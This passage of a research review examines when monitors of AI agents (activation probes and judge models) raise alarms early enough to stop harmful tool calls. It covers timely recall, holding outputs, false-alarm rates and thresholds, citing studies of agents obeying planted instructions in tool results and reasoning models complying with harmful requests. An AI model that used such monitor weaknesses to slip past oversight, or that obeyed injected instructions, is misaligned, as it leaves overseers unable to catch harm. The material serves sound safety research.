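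A monitor must also catch faults in time, not just eventually. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a system that always reveals an error eventually but may first behave normally for any number of steps. An observer would detect every error in this system but could not guarantee doing so by a given deadline. An AUROC calculated from finished runs cannot provide that guarantee either, because it does not measure when the alarm came.

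*A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) defines a system as predictable if an alarm can be raised before every fault, and only when a fault will follow. An internal signal has to meet this standard if the fault is the harmful tool call, because the signal must then predict something that the model might still not do. If the fault is instead the model's adoption of a harmful plan, the signal only has to detect something that has already happened.

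Such a prediction would give a monitor information that Schneider's monitors lack. His monitors have access only to the steps a program has already taken. He noted that knowledge of future steps would make them more powerful, but left open how much more.

### Once the output exists, a judge can read it

The timing condition explains why a late signal cannot prevent harm. An early signal is also useful because, while the model is still writing a tool call, a probe might reveal something that no reader could yet find in the text. Once the call is complete, a judge can read the tool, the recipient and the amount. A signal that arrives only then needs some other advantage. It might be more accurate than the judge, use less compute, or reveal a fact that the text does not contain.

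Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, states part of this argument mathematically. Suppose that a monitor has some body of information I before an action takes effect, and that its operators will tolerate a miss rate β, which is 1 minus recall. There is then a lowest false-alarm rate that any rule could achieve, written roc_I(β). Combining several judges cannot improve on it if they all use the same information. If I′ contains everything in I and possibly more, then

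roc_I′(β) ≤ roc_I(β)

In other words, extra information can lower the best achievable false-alarm rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

Suppose every payment call begins with the same 20 tokens and names the recipient at the end, and one recipient in ten is forbidden. At token 20, a reader of the text cannot tell forbidden payments from harmless ones, so to catch 90% of the forbidden ones it would have to block 90% of the harmless ones too. At token 60, the reader can look up the recipient and make no mistakes. An internal signal that revealed the intended recipient would therefore be very valuable at token 20 but add nothing at token 60.

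Ray's result is about the best possible use of the information, and real judges fall well short of that. A late signal could therefore still improve on a real judge by capturing something in the text that the judge missed.

Operators don't have to capture activations as the model works, because anyone with the model's weights and the exact text can run the text through the model again and obtain almost the same activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, did this for convenience in their experiments, and found that monitors trained on the reconstructed activations performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live ones.

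Their main experiment also changed the text before replaying it. They gave a model either a question with a hint about the desired answer or a proposed code change with a planted instruction to accept it. A monitor then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or instruction. The monitor was a set of small trainable additions to the same model, switched on only after the conversation ended.

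Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the computations from the original conversations and others on those from three altered versions. The first version paraphrased the input, the second put the whole conversation into a single message without changing the words, and the third only added a notice that the conversation was a replay. Across four models, the monitors trained on the original computations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the two versions that preserved the wording and 0.87 to 0.91 for the paraphrase. Across all the experiments, using the original computations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version.

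So operators who miss the live signal can recover most of it later, which removes one possible reason to give a late signal special weight. Every monitor in the comparison used the same model's activations in some form, so the experiment doesn't show that activations are useless. The original computations also helped noticeably more when a paraphrase would have changed the model's answer.

The experiment is also a good example of a fact missing from the text, since a transcript shows what the model answered but not what it would have answered without the hint. A very simple internal signal, the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers, did well on this task, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. This gap exists before the software samples either answer.

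Sometimes operators can supply the missing fact as text instead. Xu did this in the leak test by running each request again with the other customers' data changed. The second run takes extra compute, and a probe that revealed the same fact might take less.

Saving compute is probably the easiest of the three advantages to get from a late signal, since a probe reuses activations that already exist. An operator might reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate check that takes almost no extra compute, but the reason for using the signal would then be the compute it saves.

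Checks on a model's text can also come early. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks a tool call against formal rules while the model is still generating the call. If a rule requires an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening the account, the tool's name may be enough to reveal a violation before the model generates the arguments. An early probe therefore has to do better than a same-moment text baseline, a classifier given only the text visible when the probe reads the activations. It may not, since in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) a trained text baseline matched the probes even before the agent acted.

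### What if the operator holds the output?

Operators can often choose t_release, which is a problem for the claim that a signal must come before the output. They can let the model finish writing, hold the call and run the probe on the complete text. In the worked example, an alarm at token 60 came 0.1 seconds too late. If the host program waits 0.2 seconds before running each call, the same alarm stops the call with 0.1 seconds to spare and prevents the harm, even though it comes after the model has written the whole output.

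Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. In their example, a customer at a market takes some apples and should pay for them. The monitor holds back the "take" action. If payment follows immediately, the monitor emits both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. They prove that such a monitor can enforce any rule that can be checked on a single finite run. It holds back all actions until it can confirm that the sequence so far obeys the rule, then lets them through.

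Holding an action can produce better evidence than its text does. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that first runs each action in a disposable sandbox and observes what it does to the computer. For example, a harmless-looking command may start a script that contacts an outside server. The system can then apply its rules to that network connection, which someone reading the command might never have suspected.

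The difficulty is real, so the claim has to be that the signal must come before the output is released, though it may come after the model has written the text. But holding the output gives the judge time as well. In the worked example, suppose a judge needs 0.5 seconds to read the call and reach a verdict, and the program again needs 0.1 seconds to act on it. A hold of 0.6 seconds is then long enough for the judge, and the operators gain nothing from the probe's speed. They still have to compare the probe and the judge on accuracy, cost and access to facts absent from the text.

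There is a range in between. With a hold of 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, the late probe is in time and the judge is not. More generally, if H is the longest hold that users or the application will tolerate, speed favours the probe over the judge only when

H < d_judge + d_intervention

where d_judge is the time the judge takes to read the finished output and reach a verdict. A fast text classifier might fit into the same gap, so the probe would still have to outperform it. When H is zero, nothing that waits for the finished output can prevent release, and only an early signal will do.

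How long operators can hold an output depends on how soon the agent needs the result. Ligatti and colleagues distinguish monitors that may delay actions from monitors that must pass on each permitted action before considering the next one. Interactive programs usually require the stricter kind because they need an action to return a value before they can continue. Most agents work this way. For example, an agent may have to see a customer's balance before it can decide on a refund. The host can pause each call briefly, but it can't collect ten dependent calls and judge them together unless a shadow copy lets the agent continue in the meantime, as in the *Cordon* system.

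Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but a gate that must allow or block each action immediately cannot. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is already gone, and if it blocks the payment, it also disrupts customers who would have confirmed.

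Streamed text is an intermediate case because the server can hold each token until it has a score, as it did in Alfano and colleagues' tests. If a judge took half a second to score each token, the reply would be painfully slow.

### Harms that can be undone, and harms that add up

The timing condition treats release as the deadline, which is right for a leaked password but too strict for a deleted file with a backup. When people can undo an output, the deadline moves to the moment when undoing it stops working:

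t_signal + d_decision + d_repair ≤ t_irreversible

If an operator keeps backups for 30 days, an alarm the next morning is early enough to recover a lost file. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a rule that a program must return a shared resource within ten steps of taking it. If the program still holds the resource after eight steps, a monitor that can insert actions could return it in time. After eleven steps, no further action can repair the violation.

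The longer deadline helps only if somebody notices the problem before other work depends on it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines agents whose mistaken changes silently corrupt the data they are working on, so the rest of the task cannot succeed. Blocking those changes before execution made the agents both safer and more successful. An operator who planned to undo the mistakes later would first have had to notice them.

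Other harms build up over many outputs. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that may send money but must not exceed a daily limit for any one recipient. Suppose the limit is $1,000 and the assistant sends $300 at a time. The first three payments total $900 and break no rule, and the fourth would bring the total to $1,200. A judge that read only the fourth request would see an ordinary payment. To catch the violation, the monitor has to keep a running total and check before each payment that

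amount already sent + new amount ≤ limit

An alarm after the third payment comes late in the episode but early enough for the payment that matters.

Late alarms can also limit damage that has already begun. If an agent is copying 1,000 customer records to an outside server at 10 a second, and an alarm stops it after 20 seconds, 200 records have leaked but the other 800 are safe. The timing condition applies separately to each record, and the signal failed it for the first 200. Under ordinary recall, the whole episode would count as a success because the monitor raised an alarm at some point, even though 200 records leaked.

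A judge that checks every output before release might do no better here, because a single record sent to an unfamiliar address may look routine. Existing tools commonly have this limitation. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, current runtime monitors' guarantees cover one step or a short sequence, and no system reliably connects the safety of individual actions to the safety of the whole task.

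When harm accumulates, an internal signal could replace the judge even if it arrives after the first few outputs, provided that the losses up to then are acceptable. They plausibly are for spam messages or a slow drain on a computing budget. But if the first output contains the password to the whole system, a signal that arrives afterward is too late to protect the system.

### Replacing the judge or adding to it

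If the operators keep the judge, the signal has no fixed deadline. Schneider's monitors can run side by side, and an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* extends safe diagnosability to systems with several detectors, and requires only that at least one of them detects each fault before the system violates its safety rule. If the judge detects each fault in time, a slower signal does no harm. It might still send a suspicious run to a person or prompt a closer look at an account.

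Removing the judge changes this. Suppose a model makes 100 harmful tool calls, again with invented figures. The judge flags 90 of them before they run. The probe flags 95, but 30 of its alarms come after the call has run, so it prevents only 65 despite its higher recall. Keeping both would prevent at least 90. Replacing the judge with the probe would let 25 more harmful calls run.

A replacement should therefore be judged by its timely recall, the share of harmful outputs it flags early enough to stop. Gu and colleagues report the complement, the share of unsafe runs in which a monitor had not intervened by the last preventable step. It was 18.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.7% for the larger of the two models they trained themselves. All of these monitors read text. To replace one of them, an internal signal would have to match its recall by the same deadline, at a similar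 false-alarm rate.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a design in which one probe reads the activations before a tool call and estimates whether the agent needs a tool, and another estimates how risky the next action will be. The host program uses these estimates to allow the action, send it for review or block it. The estimates are available before the call runs, so they could replace a judge if they were accurate enough.

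### An early alarm can still be useless

A monitor can meet the timing condition by raising an alarm at the first token of every output, but it would then interrupt the safe ones too. Gu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their tests. A monitor called ShieldAgent failed to intervene in time on only 4.7% of unsafe runs, a far lower share than for any of the newest commercial models, but it left only 34.7% of safe runs undisturbed. Claude Sonnet 5 intervened too late or not at all on 22.2% of unsafe runs and left 88.5% of safe runs undisturbed.

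An accurate alarm can also come before the harm but too late for any available response to prevent it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robots. They saved the simulation's complete state at regular points during each attempt, then returned to those points and tried different responses. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a point from which the robot could recover with reasonable probability by carrying on as before. When the robot could also use a scripted manoeuvre, such as releasing its grip and backing away, the number rose to 34. For the other 32, none of the saved points was early enough for either response.

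Whether an alarm is in time thus depends partly on what the system can do about it. If a robot has dropped a block where it cannot reach it, a better detector won't help, but starting the task again might. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when this is worthwhile. If p is the share of attempts that fail, r the share of those failures that the monitor flags, S the average cost saved by stopping a flagged failure early and C the cost of interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

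f* = p / (1 − p) × r × S / C

S, the saving from stopping a failure, shrinks as the alarm gets later. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, the monitor flags every failure at the start, and stopping a failure saves a quarter as much as a false alarm wastes. The monitor then saves more than it wastes only if its false-alarm rate is below 2.8%. If its alarms come halfway through each failed attempt, S is half as large and the limit falls to 1.4%.

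In the robot trials, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed within a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, did worse than never intervening. These limits are strict because failures in the trials only wasted time. An operator trying to stop an irreversible payment has much more to gain from each correct alarm, so could tolerate more false ones.

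Finally, stopping an output may not stop the harm, since the agent can respond to the block. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when nobody intervenes, with a judge that is equally accurate on both. After the judge blocks the first forbidden action, one system ends the task safely and the other proposes a new violation. Operators could not tell the two apart from uninterrupted runs, however many they collected. An internal signal may look early and accurate on stored logs, but operators have to run the agent with the intervention switched on to find out whether it prevents harm.

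## How should the earliness of a signal be measured?

Calculating a monitor's timely recall requires knowing when each alarm came and when it became too late to act. Most published scores for monitors include neither time. A common method is to run a probe over a finished response, keep the highest token score as the response's score, and calculate AUROC from those scores. Suppose a response turns harmful at token 600. One probe reaches its highest score, 0.9, at token 550, and another reaches its highest score, also 0.9, at token 950. Both probes give the response the same score, so AUROC does not distinguish the first alarm, 50 tokens before the harm begins, from the second, 350 tokens after.

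De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, showed that token scores with the same AUROC can raise alarms at very different times. They altered the token scores of three probes in two ways. One shuffled the scores within each response, which spread the alarms over the whole text, and the other kept only the highest score. Neither change affects a response's highest score, so AUROC stayed the same. The first alarm preceded the failure in 95% or 96% of the flagged responses with shuffled scores, but in 1% or 2% with only the highest score.

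### Marking where a failure begins

De Negri and colleagues used repetitive degeneration as their test case. In this failure, a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. The failure has an identifiable first token, the onset, so researchers can tell whether an alarm came before or after it. For each of 3,630 prompts, they sampled ten responses from three open models, Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They capped responses at 4,096 tokens. In the main test set, between 3% and 9% of each model's responses degenerated.

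Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that reached the limit, decided whether each had degenerated and quoted the words where the loop began. Human reviewers then checked its labels in the test sets. They confirmed at least 97% of its verdicts that a response had degenerated, but they disagreed more often about the onset, keeping Claude's choice in 92% of cases for Llama, 87% for Mistral and only 74% for Apertus. In ten of the Apertus responses, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. When the onset is placed too late, an alarm raised after the loop has begun can look like an early warning.

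Even a careful reviewer needs a rule for deciding where a problem begins. De Negri and colleagues chose the first occurrence of the repeated pattern, when nothing has been repeated yet and a reader could not notice a problem. If they had chosen the second occurrence, every alarm would have looked earlier relative to the start of the problem. Lead times from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

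Some studies avoid the problem by measuring from the start or end of a run. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of an agent's run remained when the alarm came. On three of its four benchmarks, two older monitoring methods caught 81% to 100% of the failed runs, but on average at most 12% of the run was left. This measure exposes very late alarms, but an alarm with a third of the run left may still come after the agent has deleted the wrong file. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) measures from the start. Its simplest monitors flagged wrong solutions to maths problems about halfway through, but that figure does not show whether the mistake came before or after the alarm.

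### How often did the alarm come first?

De Negri and colleagues set each probe's threshold on a separate set of responses, so that at most 5% of the healthy ones triggered any alarm, and left it unchanged for the test. Their early-warning rate is the share of flagged failures in which the first alarm came before the onset. They also report the median distance between the first alarm and the onset.

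They trained linear probes to raise an alarm starting 256 tokens before the onset. A "frozen" probe reads the model's ordinary activations. For an "adapted" probe, they also trained small changes to the layers below it. These changes must not affect the model's replies, so an adapted probe needs a second pass through those layers. The table compares both with random alarms, which flag every token with the same small probability, and with the best of six simple rules that need no training.

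| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Early-warning rate, best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Early-warning rate, frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early-warning rate, adapted probe at the same layer | 70% | 66% | 31% |
| Median first alarm, frozen probe | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

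On Apertus and Llama, the probes usually gave a warning before a loop began, but on Mistral they usually did not, even though the frozen probe flagged 99% of the loops at some point and had an AUROC of 0.99. In Mistral, the signal of a coming loop may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

The warnings also depended on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. At a budget of 1%, the frozen probe's early-warning rate fell to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral, and the median first alarm came after the onset on all three. Random alarms had a higher early-warning rate on Llama, at 32%, but that rate leaves out failures that raised no alarm, and random alarms reached only 7% of Llama's loops. Multiplying the early-warning rate by recall gives the share of all loops that had an early warning, which is about 18% for the probe and 2% for random alarms. Operators need this combined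 figure because it also counts the failures that raised no alarm, which they could not have prevented.

The study also measures warning coverage, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags. On Apertus, adapting the probe raised coverage from 19% to 52%, while the early-warning rate rose only from 66% to 70%. The adapted probe also flagged 35% of earlier tokens, compared with 6% for the frozen probe. Many of its extra flags therefore came long before the onset, often in responses that already had an alarm.

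### Comparing with a clock and with chance

One of the six untrained rules flags only the last token of a response that reaches the 4,096-token limit. Every degenerate response reaches the limit and few healthy ones do, so the rule has an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models, higher than the frozen probe's on Llama and Mistral. But the rule never gives a warning, because its alarm comes when the model has already stopped, a median of roughly 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the onset. Even random alarms have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because a longer response has more chances to be flagged.

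Length can be a strong clue in other settings too. In the robot trials by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failures ended at the time limit. A monitor that claims to give early warning should therefore have to outperform a rule that raises an alarm at a fixed point that few healthy runs reach. De Negri and colleagues did not test such a rule, but it might have done well on Apertus and Llama, where the onset usually came after a healthy response would have ended. They acknowledge that their probes may partly track length.

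Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison in *CURA*, for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their monitor reads an agent's visible behaviour. On finished runs, it had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.80 for counting tokens, and the difference was not statistically significant. In live monitoring with false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor caught 41% of failures and the token count caught 34%.

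Random alarms have a precedent in research on predicting epileptic seizures. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* compares its system with a random predictor, whose chance of having an alarm in place for any given seizure is approximately

P = 1 − e^(−F × W)

Here F is the number of false alarms per hour and W is the number of hours within which a seizure must follow an alarm. With one random alarm an hour and a window of half an hour, P is 39%. A system that predicted 39% of seizures at that false-alarm rate would do no better than chance.

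### How false alarms add up

Almost the same calculation gives the chance that a monitor interrupts a harmless session. If a session has n steps, and each has an independent chance p of a false alarm, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, a 500-step session has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The table covers other rates and session lengths.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
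| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |

To interrupt only 1% of harmless 500-step sessions, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 steps.

Real steps are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence, the chance of a false alarm in a session can be anywhere from p to n × p, or from 0.1% to 50% in the 500-step example. If false alarms tend to cluster, the chance will be below 39%. Operators cannot calculate it from the rate per step, so they have to measure it on whole sessions. Huang and colleagues do this by taking the highest score from each successful run and setting the threshold so that about 10% of those scores exceed it.

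Gao argues that researchers must first decide what counts as one alarm. An alarm might interrupt a single tool call, one attempt at a task, or everything an agent does for a user. In one experiment, Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task, as if a system kept retrying, and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts. A monitor that combined text and activations, with its threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, flagged 20% of the groups. With one attempt per task and a new threshold set the same way, it flagged 12%.

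The choice also affects how fast a monitor appears to be. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens pass between the start of a made-up claim and the alarm, and allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so with independent errors about 70% of the accurate ones would have been interrupted. Itkin uses a classical lower limit on the average delay:

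delay ≥ ln(tokens per false alarm) / D

D is the average evidence that each token provides once the made-up claim has begun. Itkin estimates it at 3.5 units, which gives a limit of 1.3 tokens. Allowing one false alarm per 12,000 tokens, or roughly one per hundred texts, would raise the limit only to about 2.7 tokens.

Real detectors are much slower. Itkin's best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. The average delay was 56 to 66 tokens when Itkin included the misses.

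Model judges that check every step have the same problem with false alarms. *The Answer Is Not the Argument (2026)* had models look for errors in written reasoning one step at a time, and counted a text as flagged if the model flagged any step. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged 3% of the sound texts, but DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged 82%. On average, the models also missed more errors when they checked step by step than when they read the whole text at once.

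### Setting a threshold that holds

A threshold needs enough harmless examples behind it. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless sessions and wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most α. Gao gives the minimum number of sessions as

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Setting a threshold for a rate of 5% takes 59 sessions, because if the true rate of exceeding a score were 5%, the chance that none of the 59 exceeded it would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A rate of 1% takes 299 sessions and a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. The sessions must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one session. In a test with web agents, where the probe's AUROC was 0.87, Gao had 23 independent groups of harmless runs, too few even for a 10% rate, and set no threshold.

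Having enough examples does not guarantee a useful monitor. Gao also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing planted instructions. A probe used the agent's activations just before its next action to predict whether the agent would go on to carry out those instructions. One version had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

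The threshold for Gao's main AgentDojo probe produced a false-alarm rate of 18.7% on the test cases, although the 100 harmless cases used to set it had given 95% confidence that the rate was below 9%. If the test cases had been like the earlier ones, a rate that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the tasks had almost certainly changed in a way that raised the false-alarm rate.

In De Negri and colleagues' study, the thresholds failed differently. On programming and medical prompts held out of training, the frozen probe's early-warning rate on Llama fell from 59% to 20%, and its median alarm moved to 83 tokens after the onset. The probes' false-alarm rates also fell, to below 1%, so checking only those rates would have missed the loss of early warning.

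### What was already visible?

Hospitals have had similar trouble with early-warning systems. De Negri and colleagues cite Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues' (2024) evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model had apparently been using traces of the doctors' suspicions in the record. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut (2026)* explains that lead time does not rule this out, because an alarm can come hours before the recorded event and still come after the clinicians have recognised the problem.

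A probe can do the same with a user's request. If someone asks for help stealing passwords, a probe may raise an alarm before the model replies, but anyone who read the request could have raised the same alarm. Comparing the probe with a same-moment text baseline tests for this. To make the comparison fair, researchers train the baseline on the same examples and labels as the probe, and set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate per session.

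The baseline has to be strong, because a probe can easily beat a weak one. De Negri and colleagues compared their probes with simple rules that used the text or the model's confidence in each token. Unlike the probes, these rules were not learned from examples, so the study shows that the probes gave warning but not whether a trained text classifier could have matched them. Gao's baseline for AgentDojo was much stronger, using word and character patterns, tool names, and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model given the same history. Activations improved on the text baseline in some of Gao's tests but not in others.

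Gao also shows what such an improvement can mean. A model computes its activations from the text, so if O is all the text it has read, A its activations and Y what happens next, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the information that A provides about Y to someone who already has O. An ideal reader with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from the activations. A real classifier may gain a lot, because the model has already done much of the interpretation. A probe that beats the baseline has an advantage in accuracy or compute, but it has not necessarily found information that is missing from the text. The baseline must also receive all of the model's input. If researchers leave out the operator's instructions, for example, the probe may do better only because the text classifier had less information.

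### What a claim of early warning should report

De Negri and colleagues' early-warning rate includes alarms raised just one token before the onset, although nobody could act on them. Seizure researchers have a stricter rule. In *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network*, a prediction counts as correct only if the seizure comes after a reserved interval, which should be long enough for the patient to respond. If the seizure comes before the interval ends, the alarm counts as false.

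For AI models, the timing condition determines which interval to use. At 50 tokens a second, the frozen probe's median lead of 172 tokens on Apertus is 3.4 seconds. A program could stop the model in that time, probably even after waiting for a short verdict from a judge model, but a person who needs 20 seconds to respond could not. The median also doesn't show the shorter leads, which are the most likely to fail the condition.

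A claim that a monitor gives early warning should therefore report:

- the event from which researchers measure lead time, such as the onset of a failure or the release of a tool call, and how reliably people agree on when it happened
- timely recall for the intended response, calculated over all harmful sessions
- the spread of lead times, in tokens and in seconds
- the false-alarm rate per session on new tasks, with the threshold fixed in advance, and the number of independent harmless sessions used to set it
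- the same results for random alarms, for a clock and for the same-moment text baseline, all at the same false-alarm rate

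## Can a signal be read before the answer begins?

With a reasoning model, operators can read a signal before the answer begins, either at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or during the reasoning. Both usually leave plenty of time. If a model reasons for 1,500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, an alarm at the end of the prompt comes 30 seconds before the answer starts, which is long enough even for a person to respond. Accuracy is the harder problem, because the signal has to predict something that may not be determined yet.

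### What the prompt already settles

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with lists of available tools. They trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks. Accuracy then dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning just over 80% of the time.

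A model's decision about whether to call a tool may be unusually easy to predict, because it depends largely on the request and the list of tools. Other decisions form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that has to decide whether to intervene. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) tries to predict needless tool calls, among other mistakes. *SPORK* (2026), a method for speeding up agents, makes the model start a tool call almost immediately, then compares that call with the one the model makes after reasoning. It does not use an activation probe.

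| What the researchers predicted | Measure | At or near the end of the prompt | At the end of the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to intervene (*Why2Speak*) | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| A needless tool call by Qwen3-4B (*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*) | Average precision | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| The exact arguments of a tool call by Qwen3-32B (*SPORK*) | Share correct | 7.6% | 97.5% |

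(Average precision is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different thresholds.)

The last row comes from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On the same tasks, the early test got the tool's name right 98.3% of the time. This difference matters for monitoring because the harm is often in the arguments. For example, an early signal might show that the model is about to make a payment, but not who will receive it.

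A good probe can still find only a weak signal at the end of the prompt. *Why2Speak* probed that position in a model that decided without reasoning and got an AUROC of 0.997. With reasoning switched on, the probe barely beat a text classifier, which scored 0.63, apparently because the model had not yet decided.

Sampling also limits what a probe can predict before the answer begins. The activations at the end of a prompt are essentially the same every time the model processes it, but the reasoning differs from run to run. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request in three runs out of ten. A probe at the end of the prompt gives all ten runs the same score. Even if that score matches the true rate of 0.3, it can't identify the three harmful runs, so operators relying on it must block all ten or none. A probe applied to the reasoning can do better because the runs have diverged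 by then.

### Predicting a harmful answer from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this with five open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Training these models to reason about maths and science had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The researchers gave them harmful requests from the benchmarks StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, and tried to predict whether each final response would be safe. A monitor had to predict whether the model would comply, and recognising a harmful request didn't help because every request was harmful.

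To collect examples, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. The benchmark's evaluator then labelled each answer. Their probe read the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. They compared the probe with models and people that read the text: GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, ModernBERT (a smaller language model they trained for the task), the benchmarks' harmfulness classifiers, and seven graduate students.

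They scored the monitors mainly by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this study, a "positive" is a safe response, so F1 measures how well a monitor picks out the refusals.

The students judged 60 examples. Those who had first studied 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52 out of 100, and the others averaged 57. Several complained that a harmful answer could follow even when the reasoning described the request as harmful. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, did better than the students and the GPT models. With more data, it scored 69 on StrongReject with the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano, 52 for the best harmfulness classifier and 44 for ModernBERT.

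The probe's lead was less clear on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It still had the highest F1, but a text classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, by a small margin on one model and by seven points on the other. That measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so part of the probe's F1 advantage may have come from where each classifier's threshold fell.

Chan and colleagues tested early prediction by applying the probe to part of the reasoning to predict the response that followed the full reasoning. On s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The pattern was the same whether the model had 500 or 4,000 tokens to reason. They estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half the reasoning.

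They also trained probes to predict a fixed distance ahead. Given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, these probes predicted the response 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, F1 fell to 35 to 40. A sentence in these runs averaged about 17 tokens, so 50 sentences is roughly 840 tokens, or 17 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A judge model could easily reach a verdict in that time.

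Two gaps in the evidence make it hard to judge how useful such a warning would be to an operator. The readers of the text were tested only on predicting the response that immediately followed the reasoning they had read, so the probe's longer-range predictions can't be compared with predictions from the text available at the same moment. The data also included no harmless requests, so the results don't show how often the probe would interrupt ordinary users. Chan and colleagues suggest stopping the reasoning when the probe predicts a harmful response, but they did not try it.

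### Following the score from token to token

A live monitor has to produce a score at every token, and those scores can be erratic. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tracked the scores of probes for harmful responses and maths errors through the prompt and reasoning of seven models. When a probe read one token at a time, its score changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, so whether it crossed a threshold would have depended heavily on when someone checked.

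Their solution was to keep the strongest evidence so far. A small network φ turns each token's activations into a list of features, and the probe records the highest value that each feature has reached. For a single layer, the calculation is

u_t = max(φ(h_1), …, φ(h_t))

score_t = sigmoid(w·u_t + b)

The values in u_t can only rise, but the score can still fall because some of the weights in w are negative. Using u_t raised the average AUROC for predicting harmful responses from 0.72 to 0.925 on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Averaging over the tokens so far instead worked almost as well, at 0.913.

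Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the score's curve, including its slope, volatility and final value. Before a safe response, the score typically dropped as the reasoning began. The second classifier helped most where the original probe had transferred badly to new data. The probe's AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and in those 34, using the curve's shape raised it by an average of 21.7 percentage points.

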